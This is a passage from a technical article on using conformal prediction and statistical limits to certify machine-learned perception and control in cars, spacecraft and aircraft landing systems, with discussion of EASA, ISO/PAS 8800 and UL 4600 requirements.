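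The limit also has a Beta form, for much the same reason as coverage does. We can model each run as drawing a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and failing if that number is below p. Then k or fewer runs fail exactly when the (k+1)th smallest number is at least p. That number follows a Beta(k+1, n−k) distribution, so the upper limit is its 1−δ quantile.

With no failures, the equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, as in the alarm calculation, so the limit is 1 − δ^(1/n), or roughly ln(1/δ)/n. Since ln 20 is about 3, the 95% limit is about 3/n. After 1,000 runs, this limit is 0.30% with no failures, 0.47% with one and 0.63% with two. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 runs with no failures, 473 with one or 628 with two. A limit of one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure, and aviation has even stricter requirements for catastrophic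 failures.

The normal approximation is unsafe here because it can set the upper limit on the failure rate too low. For two failures in 1,000 runs, it gives a limit of 0.43%, while Clopper–Pearson gives 0.63%. For no failures, it gives zero. GS and colleagues reject it for this reason. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) also prefers Clopper–Pearson to the Wilson interval, a better approximation that can still be too narrow near 0 or 1, even though this makes the controller more cautious.

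The calculation assumes that the team tests one fixed controller. If the team repairs the controller after a failure, the count starts again from zero. Stopping the test as soon as the limit looks good enough also invalidates the stated confidence.

### What the Beta distribution of safety means

In the second stage of their method, Tabbara and colleagues run the complete filter from N new starting states and count the k runs that reach a failure state. They state in their theorem that the probability of a safe run follows a Beta(N−k, k+1) distribution. This can't be literally true, because a fixed policy has a single, unknown probability of a safe run, and only k varies between tests. In the proof, they also set the target miss rate to (k+1)/(N+1) after counting the failures, but conformal prediction requires choosing the target before seeing the data.

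The formula is still useful because the 5% quantile of its distribution is the exact 95% lower limit on the probability of a safe run. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) gives the same limit in terms of successes. For two failures in 1,000 runs, the limit is 99.37%. The distribution's mean is higher, at 99.70%, but it is not a 95% lower limit.

For the 50 highway trials, the same calculation gives an upper limit on the violation rate of 9.1% for the best single filter, which had one violation, and 12.1% for the combined filter, which had two. The worst filter had 11 violations, which implies a rate of at least 12.8%, so it was probably worse than the best one. The smaller differences between the other filters could easily be due to chance.

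Even the 9.1% applies only to a filter chosen before the trials. If five filters all had a true violation rate of 9.1% and the team tested them independently, there would be a 23% chance that at least one of them had zero or one violations. A team that picks the filter with the fewest violations has to test it again on new runs.

### What to measure besides crashes

A car that never sets off has no collisions, so 1,000 runs would put the upper limit on its collision rate at 0.30%. GS and colleagues call such a controller "safe but useless". They therefore count a run as a failure if the controller either misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget. This works well for accepting or rejecting a controller, but a 1% failure rate could consist entirely of crashes or entirely of late arrivals. It is better to report the two rates separately, each with its own limit. If each limit has 95% confidence,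 both hold with at least 90% confidence.

For the braking car, the team should count overestimates beyond the margin separately from large underestimates, and record the size of each error and the car's speed at the time. It should also report the width of the margin and the share of time the car spends under the backup policy. Even if it rarely crashes, a car that spends a third of every trip in emergency braking is not ready for use, and it depends heavily on a backup policy that may have had little testing of its own.

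Completion rates can also mislead if they count only the cases where the planner returned a plan. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026), the share of returned plans that completed the task rose from about 80% to 100% as the required coverage rose from 30% to 90%, but the planner found a plan less often because the margins were wider. A planner that returned a plan in only one case out of 20 would have a 100% completion rate if every plan it returned completed the task.

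Choosing a model by coverage alone can even select the worse one. Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, trained networks on synthetic pictures to estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation, and calibrated a 90% region for each. The weakest networks had close to 90% coverage on new synthetic pictures, but their regions contained 42% to 56% of all possible orientations, far too many to navigate by. On real photographs under harsh light, one of these weak designs covered the true orientation 53% to 59% of the time, compared with 9% to 13% for a better design. But the weak design's average error was larger, at 2.00 radians compared with 1.53, and random guessing would give about 2.2.

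### When a good average hides a bad condition

Suppose the car's bound fails in 20 of 1,000 runs, or 2%, and 100 of the 1,000 runs take place in rain. If 15 of the 20 failures occur in rain, the failure rate is 15% in rain and about 0.6% in dry runs. The 95% upper limit is 2.9% for the overall failure rate and about 22% for the rate in rain.

Conditional coverage means coverage within a particular situation instead of on average. As Vovk's result on exact inputs implies, no useful method can guarantee it for every single camera image without further assumptions. Applied to the car's lower bound on the gap, the proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues runs as follows:

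1. Assume that a method achieves 95% coverage for every image under every possible distribution. Pick one exact image x, which has zero probability of appearing because images vary continuously.
2. Now change the world slightly, so that with a tiny probability ε an approach shows exactly x and the true gap is zero. In this world x always means a gap of zero, so when the method sees x, it must allow for that gap with probability at least 95%.
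3. The n calibration cases include one of the added approaches with probability at most nε. The method therefore almost always receives the same data in both worlds and has to behave the same way.
4. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, the method must allow for a gap of zero at least 95% of the time in the original world too.

The same holds for every image, so the method is no more useful than one that doesn't use the camera and assumes a gap of zero in a random 95% of cases. This is true even if the real distribution is smooth and simple, because the method must also work for distributions that aren't.

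The partial remedy is to calibrate separately for groups chosen in advance, such as day and night. If all the cases are exchangeable, those within a group are too, so the ranking argument applies within each group. Statisticians call the general version Mondrian conformal prediction.

Each group needs enough data to set its own margin. At a 5% target, that means at least 19 cases for the average guarantee and 59 for 95% confidence. Three kinds of weather, two light levels, three distance ranges and two speed ranges make 36 groups, which together need at least 684 cases for the average guarantee and 2,124 for 95% confidence. The rarest group usually determines how much data the team must collect. If heavy rain at night makes up 1% of approaches, a team that collects approaches at random needs about 1,900 to get 19 in those conditions. The car must also be able to recognise the group while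 driving. Within each group the guarantee is still only an average, so the error rate can be above the target in a downpour if it is low enough in drizzle.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a cruder method that doesn't require naming the groups. If the overall miss rate is at most 0.5%, then the miss rate in any group that makes up at least a tenth of approaches is at most 5%. This method requires only 199 cases, but it widens the margin in all conditions, including on clear days.

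Choosing a different score may only shift low coverage from one group of targets to another. When Dolgov measured position errors in metres, coverage on new synthetic pictures was 92.9% for the nearest fifth of targets and 80.9% for the farthest. When Dolgov divided the errors by distance, coverage was 73.9% for the nearest fifth and 96.4% for the farthest.

Testing by group takes as much data as calibrating by group. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate in rain is below 2%, the team needs 149 wet runs without a miss. Ten wet runs would prove very little, because a controller with a 15% miss rate has a 20% chance of completing all ten without a miss.

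### Finding out why a guarantee failed

The calibration procedure itself can contain mistakes. The tutorial *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, by Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, describes how to check it by repetition. One test checks the average guarantee by drawing a new calibration set and one new case many times and counting how often the bound holds. Another checks how much coverage varies by using many new cases with each calibration set and comparing the spread of coverage with the Beta distribution. In the tutorial's simulated robot example, 500 repetitions with a 95% target gave coverage of 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% for calibration sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 cases. The differences are about what chance would produce.

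With real data, a team can imitate this by repeatedly splitting its recorded cases into calibration and test sets. For 99 calibration cases and 200 test cases, coverage should vary with a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. But shuffling individual cases hides differences between days, as in Luo and colleagues' test for clustering, so the team should also split the data by whole days, cars or routes. If coverage then varies much more, cases from the same day, car or route share causes of error.

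| Sign | Likely cause | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Misses cluster in a few runs or days | A shared cause, such as fog or a dirty lens | Compare miss rates by day, car and route |
| Errors drift towards one side | A changed sensor, such as a tilted camera | Track the signed error over time |
| The margin grows at every recalibration | The controller's caution creates new errors, or the predictor is getting worse | Hold the margin fixed for several rounds |
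| Results change when the team redraws the calibration set | Too few independent cases, or a margin that depends on a few extreme errors | Compare the spread with the expected one |
| Violations increase as the margin widens | A backup policy in unfamiliar states | Test the backup policy alone from those states |

The first two checks can be quite sensitive. With a 2% miss rate and 20 independent runs a day, about one 50-day test in 500 would include a day with five or more misses. Drift can show up before any miss occurs, because every error is either an overestimate or an underestimate. If the network normally overestimates the gap half the time, the chance of 65 or more overestimates in 100 independent runs is about 0.2%.

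Holding the margin fixed helps distinguish between the two explanations for its growth. If the errors stop growing, the controller's own behaviour was probably the cause. If they keep growing, something else is changing, and recalibrating again will only adjust the margin to that change.

### How much a simulated test shows about reality

A simulator can produce thousands of independent runs overnight, but the 3/n limit then applies only to failures in the simulator. Two studies from November 2026 measured the gap between simulation and reality using SPEED+, a public dataset with about 60,000 synthetic pictures of a spacecraft and 9,531 real photographs of a mock-up. Some of the photographs were taken in soft light and others under a harsh lamp.

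The regions predicted by Dolgov's better networks contained the true orientation in about 90% of new synthetic pictures. On real photographs, this coverage fell to between 21% and 38% in soft light and between 9% and 15% in harsh light. For one design, restoring 90% coverage in harsh light would have required regions containing about 78% of all orientations. Adjusting the networks to unlabelled real photographs reduced their errors, but coverage in harsh light was still only 11% to 20%.

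In the design trained without altered images, coverage of the position in harsh light fell from 58.4% for the nearest fifth of targets to 0.1% for the farthest fifth. The network greatly underestimated the distance to far targets, which would be an error on the cautious side for a spacecraft that brakes according to distance. Coverage alone doesn't show this, because it counts errors in every direction.

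*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) used a much more accurate network that first locates 11 known points on the spacecraft. Sometimes the method finds no position and orientation consistent with all the points, and this empty set serves as a warning. In a silent failure, the set looks normal but excludes the true position and orientation. The paper also calibrated on synthetic pictures that another network altered to look like the real photographs. The table gives results for a 90% target.

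| Light | Calibration pictures | Coverage | Failures with a warning | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | Synthetic | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| Soft | Altered | 93.6% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Harsh | Synthetic | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| Harsh | Altered | 92.9% | 4.2% | 2.9% |

The altered pictures helped a great deal, but they also made the regions much larger. In two example photographs, the typical radius around each point grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. The network that altered the pictures had also trained on the real test photographs, without their labels, and a mission would rarely have such representative pictures in advance.

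The gap depended strongly on the target. With synthetic calibration and a 95% target, coverage on real photographs was above 96% in both kinds of light. With an 80% target, it was 31.2% in soft light and 10.6% in harsh light. A team that checked only the 95% target would have missed this shortfall, so several targets are worth testing even if the controller will use only one.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) corrects the result of a large simulated test using a small number of trials run both in reality and in simulation. Suppose the controller fails in 1% of 10,000 simulated runs, and in 200 paired trials it fails six times in reality and twice in simulation. The corrected estimate adds the difference in the paired failure rates, 4/200, to the original 1%, giving 3%.

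The number of real trials still limits what the team can conclude about rare failures. Even if reality and simulation agreed in all 200 pairs, the controller could fail in reality but not in simulation in up to about 1.5% of runs, by the 3/n rule. More simulator runs would not reduce that figure.

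## Using the guarantee in a certification case

A calibrated margin and a successful test are evidence, but a regulator or safety board must still decide whether the car may go on the road. The team presents its argument to them in a structured form called an assurance case. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and the team divides this into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support with a test, calculation or inspection. The team also states the operating conditions, because a claim true on a dry motorway may be false on ice. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people.

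For the braking car, the top claim might be that it stops short of stationary vehicles with an acceptably low collision rate on motorways, in daylight, in no more than light rain, and at up to 100 km/h. Three sub-claims could support it:

1. The network's estimate rarely exceeds the true gap by more than the margin.
2. When the estimate stays within the margin, the controller and brakes stop the car in time.
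3. When the car leaves the stated conditions or a part fails, the car detects this and a working backup takes over.

Conformal prediction supports only sub-claim 1. Suppose the team records 299 separate approaches, scores each by its largest overestimate, and installs the worst score, 3.1 m, as the margin. The calibration then supports this statement:

*With 95% confidence over the draw of the calibration approaches, the estimate never exceeds the true gap by more than 3.1 m in at least 99% of approaches drawn from the same distribution.*

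Each assumption behind the statement, or behind its use in the larger argument, needs evidence of its own.

| Assumption | Separate evidence | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration and future approaches are independent draws from one distribution | A sampling plan for the stated roads and weather, and a comparison of errors by day and car | The 99% describes conditions the car no longer meets |
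| The measured gaps are correct | Accuracy tests of the reference instrument | An instrument that reads 0.2 m too long hides 0.2 m of every overestimate |
| The model is frozen | Version records for the network, camera and software | An update can increase the errors while the margin stays the same |
| The margin doesn't change the errors | Calibration approaches driven with the margin active | Other drivers may cut in more often |
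| The controller and brakes work | Track tests and reachability analysis | The car can crash although the bound holds |
| The backup works | Tests that start where it would take over | Switching to it may cause the crash |
| The car detects a shift in conditions | Tests of the rain sensor and other monitors, then records from use | The car relies on the margin in weather it doesn't cover |

If sub-claims 2 and 3 fail in at most 0.1% and 0.2% of approaches, the chance that any of the three fails is at most 1.3%, however the failures depend on each other. This is far too high for a collision rate. Most misses would not cause a collision, but the team needs further evidence to show how many would.

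### Finding the runway

In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) proposed conformal prediction for a similar sub-claim in aviation. They studied the first stage of a system that uses a camera to help an aircraft land. In that stage, a neural network draws a box around the runway. The system then crops the image to that box, locates the runway's corners, and calculates the aircraft's position from them.

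A box that is too small is the dangerous error because it can cut off corners, and the position estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than three corners. A box that is too large keeps all the corners but makes their locations less precise.

The researchers, several of them at Airbus, trained small versions of two fast object detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, on 11,546 synthetic images from LARD, a public dataset of runways seen during approach and landing. They used another 2,886 synthetic images for validation. The conformal experiments used a test set of 2,315 real and synthetic images.

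Their score is one-sided. For each side of the predicted box, it measures how far the runway extends past that side, and is negative if the runway stops short of it. They chose a target miss rate of 30%, allowed 7.5% for each of the four sides, and moved each side outwards by its own margin. In one version, the margin was a fixed number of pixels. In the other, it was a fixed percentage of the box's width or height.

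They also introduced conformal mAP (C-mAP), a variant of mean average precision (mAP), the standard metric for object detectors. mAP combines precision, the share of boxes that are correct, with recall, the share of objects found. It counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true box by enough. C-mAP also requires the box to contain the whole object.

| Detector and margin | Coverage | Average margin per side | mAP | C-mAP |
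|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, none | – | 0 | 96.9% | 0.8% |
| YOLOv5, fixed | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels | 92.7% | 56.9% |
| YOLOv5, percentage | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels | 96.2% | 55.8% |
| YOLOv6, none | – | 0 | 98.1% | 1.3% |
| YOLOv6, fixed | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels | 95.1% | 55.8% |
| YOLOv6, percentage | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels | 96.7% | 52.7% |

Both detectors scored almost perfectly on the standard measure, but very few of their boxes contained the whole runway. Most of the boxes that cut off part of the runway must have missed only a little of it. When Zouzou and colleagues averaged the results over requirements that the box contain from 80% to 100% of the runway, the uncalibrated detectors scored 47% and 52%, and the calibrated ones scored 81% to 82%.

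C-mAP seems to give little information beyond coverage in this experiment. With one runway per image, precision and recall are both close to the coverage, so C-mAP is roughly the coverage squared. For YOLOv5 with a fixed margin, coverage is 77.1% and its square is 59%, close to the reported C-mAP of 57%. By the same reasoning, about a tenth of the uncalibrated boxes contained the whole runway. If each side were independently as likely to fall just inside the true edge as just outside it, the share would be one in 16.

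A percentage margin adds many pixels to a nearby runway and few to a distant one, which probably raised the average margin. Zouzou and colleagues interpret the larger percentage margins as a sign of lower model confidence, but both kinds of margin were applied to the same network, so its accuracy can't explain the difference.

The equal split between the four sides may not suit landing. If the wings are level and the runway is straight ahead, the runway's two near corners lie on the bottom edge of the box and its two far corners lie on the top edge. A small cut at the top or bottom therefore removes two corners and leaves too few, while a small cut on the left or right removes only one. A designer could set stricter targets for the top and bottom and relax those for the left and right.

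The study shows that the method works for this sub-function, but as certification evidence it has large gaps:

- The target allows the box to cut off part of the runway in three images out of ten. A 0.1% target would allow 0.025% per side and need at least 3,999 images, more than the whole test set.
- The guarantee covers single images, while a landing depends on a long series of related ones.
- If the network doesn't detect the runway at all, there is no box to enlarge, so missed runways need a separate limit.
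- The guarantee is for the mixture of real and synthetic images. If a fifth of them were real and coverage on the synthetic ones was 85%, coverage on the real ones could be as low as 10% with the average still at 70%.

### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024 as non-binding guidance for applicants. EASA asks them to list each source of uncertainty and classify it as aleatory (randomness, such as sensor noise) or epistemic (a lack of knowledge, such as conditions missing from the training data). If the safety assessment is quantitative, the applicant must also estimate the probability of each failure mode conservatively.

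EASA asks for quantified uncertainty in some cases. Its safety-assessment guidance suggests that a model's uncertainty estimates could feed monitoring functions that contribute to the safety case. The guidance doesn't name conformal prediction, but conformal prediction could supply such estimates. However, a conformal margin doesn't separate inherent randomness from lack of knowledge, and it covers lack of knowledge only to the extent that it shows up in the calibration cases.

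One of EASA's example procedures is close to conformal calibration. The applicant measures the model's error on a sample, allows for how much worse it may be on new data, and converts the result into a failure probability. EASA describes such bounds as holding "for almost all data sets on average over all inputs". The two-parameter conformal guarantee has the same form, with confidence over calibration sets and coverage averaged over situations. EASA warns that applicants must account for this averaging, and asks them to study the parts of the operating conditions where errors are high. It also says that connecting probabilities from machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs more research.

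The concept paper has separate performance checks for the trained model and the version that runs in operation. A margin should be calibrated on the operational version, because converting a network to run on aircraft hardware can change its errors.

Under the most important restriction, EASA says it will initially accept machine-learning components only if they contain no items at development assurance level A or B. Aviation assigns these levels by the severity of a failure, from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no safety effect. EASA says it will revisit the restriction as experience grows.

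Binding rules are still in preparation. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press summary, calls the requirements technology-independent, which suggests that they leave the choice of statistical method open. Comments closed in March 2026, and the proposal was still awaiting EASA's responses in September (Ryan 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

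EASA (2026) also opened a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and operations in which the human is remote or absent. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants, among other things, whether their evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions and how they will detect data drift after deployment. An applicant cannot answer either question with a conformal guarantee alone.

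SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, are writing a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025. In slides on that draft, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) limit the first issue to supervised models that don't adapt, up to level C. A frozen distance estimator with a fixed margin would fit this scope, but a backup policy trained by reinforcement learning would not. EUROCAE planned a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027. It is less clear whether a margin that adjusts itself in operation would fit, because the network stays frozen while the complete system's behaviour changes with experience.

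The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in use, and favours starting with lower-risk applications. It consists of principles and planned work, and does not set a miss rate or a calibration procedure.

### What road-vehicle standards ask for

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in the safety-related systems of road vehicles. It extends existing standards on malfunctions and on hazards that arise when a system works as designed but not well enough. An overestimated gap is a hazard of the second kind, because the network can run without fault and still give a wrong distance. The document includes guidance on assurance arguments for AI systems, and a calibrated miss rate could serve as evidence in such an argument.

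UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. It lists what the case must address but does not prescribe a technology or a numerical limit on risk, so the developer has to justify both the target miss rate and the method. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, used to check during operation whether a claim in the case still holds. For the braking car, one indicator could be the share of approaches in which the overestimate exceeds 3.1 m. If this share rose above 1%, the team would know the calibration claim had failed, even if no car had crashed.

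### One failure in a billion flight hours

For large aeroplanes, the usual limit on catastrophic failures is an average of one per billion flight hours. The table shows how many independent cases direct calibration would need if each case were one flight hour and a miss counted as a failure.

| Severity of failure | Limit per flight hour | Cases for the average guarantee | Cases for 95% confidence |
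|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 99,999 | About 300,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 9,999,999 | About 30 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 999,999,999 | About 3 billion |

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 333 years to complete a billion hours. Counting landings instead of hours helps only slightly, because with one landing every two hours, the limit becomes two in a billion landings, which still requires about 500 million cases.

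Aviation doesn't demonstrate such low failure rates by direct testing either. Engineers combine the failure rates of separate components. Multiplying the rates of calibrated components is valid only if their failures are independent. If they are, three components that each fail in one approach in a thousand would all fail together in one in a billion. 999 cases are enough to calibrate each component.

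Suppose one approach in a hundred takes place in fog. Each of the three components fails in 10% of foggy approaches and never otherwise, and their failures within the fog are independent. Each component still fails in one approach in a thousand overall, but all three fail together in 0.01 × 0.1³, or one in 100,000. Multiplying the three overall failure rates would give one in a billion, which understates the danger by a factor of 10,000.

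EASA asks applicants who duplicate a function to check that items required to be independent have uncorrelated errors. This check can be weak, because small everyday errors can be uncorrelated even if both items fail in the same conditions, such as fog. In the runway study, Zouzou and colleagues found no clear correlation between the two detectors in how well their boxes overlapped the true ones. But both detectors were trained on the same synthetic images, so they may still fail together.

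A team can avoid assuming independence by measuring how often the backup fails when the main system has already failed:

P(both fail) = P(main fails) × P(backup fails, given that the main has failed).

The probability that both systems fail always equals the main system's miss rate times the backup's failure rate on those misses, but using this formula saves no data. To show with 95% confidence that the backup fails in at most 1% of the main system's misses, the team needs 299 misses without a backup failure. If the main system misses in 1% of approaches, collecting them takes about 29,900 approaches. Showing directly that both systems fail together in at most one approach in 10,000 takes about the same number. Multiplying the two systems' separate failure rates needs less data only because it assumes that the failures are independent.

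Engineers can produce misses artificially, for example by adding 5 m to the network's estimate on a test track. This shows whether the backup can handle an error of that size, but not whether fog that causes such an error in real use would also blind the backup.

### Whether certifiers should accept conformal evidence

Supporters value the method because it takes little effort to apply and works with almost any model. Zouzou and colleagues note that it can be added to existing networks without changing how they are trained. It also provides a guarantee, which a detector's raw confidence scores do not. A reviewer can recompute the margin from a sorted list of scores, and the assumptions are short enough to write down and dispute.

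Supporters can also point out that certifiers accept ordinary software without a failure rate. EASA explains that safety assessments usually treat only hardware as failing at random, and rely on a disciplined development process to keep software errors acceptably rare. A calibrated miss rate therefore gives a regulator more numerical evidence than it usually receives about software.

Critics reply that the comparison is unfair to ordinary software. Engineers can trace each requirement of ordinary software to a part of the design and inspect that part, but they can't do this for a network that learned its behaviour from training examples. The argument for a network therefore has to rely more on tests, although, as the table shows, tests alone can't reach the highest levels of confidence.

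Aviation's limits are average probabilities per flight hour, so the common objection that conformal guarantees hold only on average is partly misplaced. The objection is stronger against averaging over calibration sets and conditions, because certifiers approve one installed margin and expect it to be safe in each condition where they permit its use. A high-confidence guarantee for each condition would address this objection but require much more data.

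Conformal methods that use symmetric scores ignore which error is harmful. The runway study and the braking car avoid this problem by using one-sided scores. Limiting how severe the errors are requires a bound on expected loss, with an agreed maximum.

The most serious objection is that the guarantee depends on assumptions that cannot be proved. A calibration set cannot show that next winter will resemble the conditions in which it was collected. Any statistical test of a learned component has the same limitation, including a long run of accident-free driving, so switching to another statistical method would not avoid it. This is a reason not to rely on statistics alone to prevent a catastrophic outcome.

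### Calibrating a monitored sub-function

A middle position is to use conformal evidence for a sub-function that a conventional component monitors. In the braking car, radar could check the camera. Suppose the network overestimates the gap by more than 3.1 m in at most 1% of approaches, and the radar underestimates it by more than 0.5 m in at most 0.1%. The network's estimate then exceeds the radar's by more than 3.6 m in at most 1.1% of approaches, whether or not the two errors are independent. The car can treat any larger excess as an alarm and act on the radar reading.

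In heavy rain, an overestimate of 11 m would set off the alarm at once if the radar was still accurate. As long as the radar reads no more than 0.5 m too long, the network's estimate can be at most 3.6 + 0.5 = 4.1 m too long without setting off the alarm. A car that allows for an error of 4.1 m is then protected even if the calibration assumptions are false. The conformal guarantee only limits how often the alarm interrupts normal driving, so a distribution shift would cause extra alarms instead of collisions.

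The safety claim now depends mainly on the radar. A claim about radar may be easier to support, because engineers understand how radar fails, but it still needs evidence for the situation in question. Many automotive radar systems have ignored stationary objects to avoid braking for signs and bridges. A car with such a radar would have no useful check when approaching a stopped vehicle.

A similar design could make learned landing guidance easier to certify. If a conventional monitor reliably detects wrong guidance and the pilot can abandon the landing, a bad runway box causes a second approach instead of a crash. Because that outcome is less severe, a higher failure rate is acceptable, and it may be feasible to calibrate for that rate directly. The certification case then also needs strong evidence for the monitor and the pilot's response. EASA's conference paper warns that simply placing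 a human "in the loop" is not enough.

### Combining statistical confidence with doubt

An assurance case usually contains several statistical sub-claims. If five of them each have 95% confidence, the confidence that all five hold is at least 75%, since the chances of error can add up to 25%. To reach 95% for the whole set, the team can establish each sub-claim with 99% confidence. For a 1% miss rate, this raises the minimum number of calibration approaches from 299 to 459.

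Doubt about the assumptions is harder to include, because it is a judgement and not a frequency. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability x that the calibration assumptions are false, and accepts a miss rate of at most y if they are true. In the worst case, every approach is a miss when they are false, so the reviewer's overall probability of a miss is at most

(1 − x)y + x.

With y = 1% and x = 5%, the total is 5.95%. Collecting ten times as much data to reduce y to 0.1% lowers the total only to 5.1%. A monitor that catches 90% of misses when the assumptions are false would reduce the probability of an undetected miss to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%, or 1.45%.

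The same formula shows why a conformal guarantee can't by itself support a claim of one in a billion. Even with a large enough calibration set, the reviewer would have to be almost certain of the assumptions, with x below one in a billion. Nobody can have that much confidence in a sampling plan or a weather forecast, and a false assumption may be false for the whole fleet at once.
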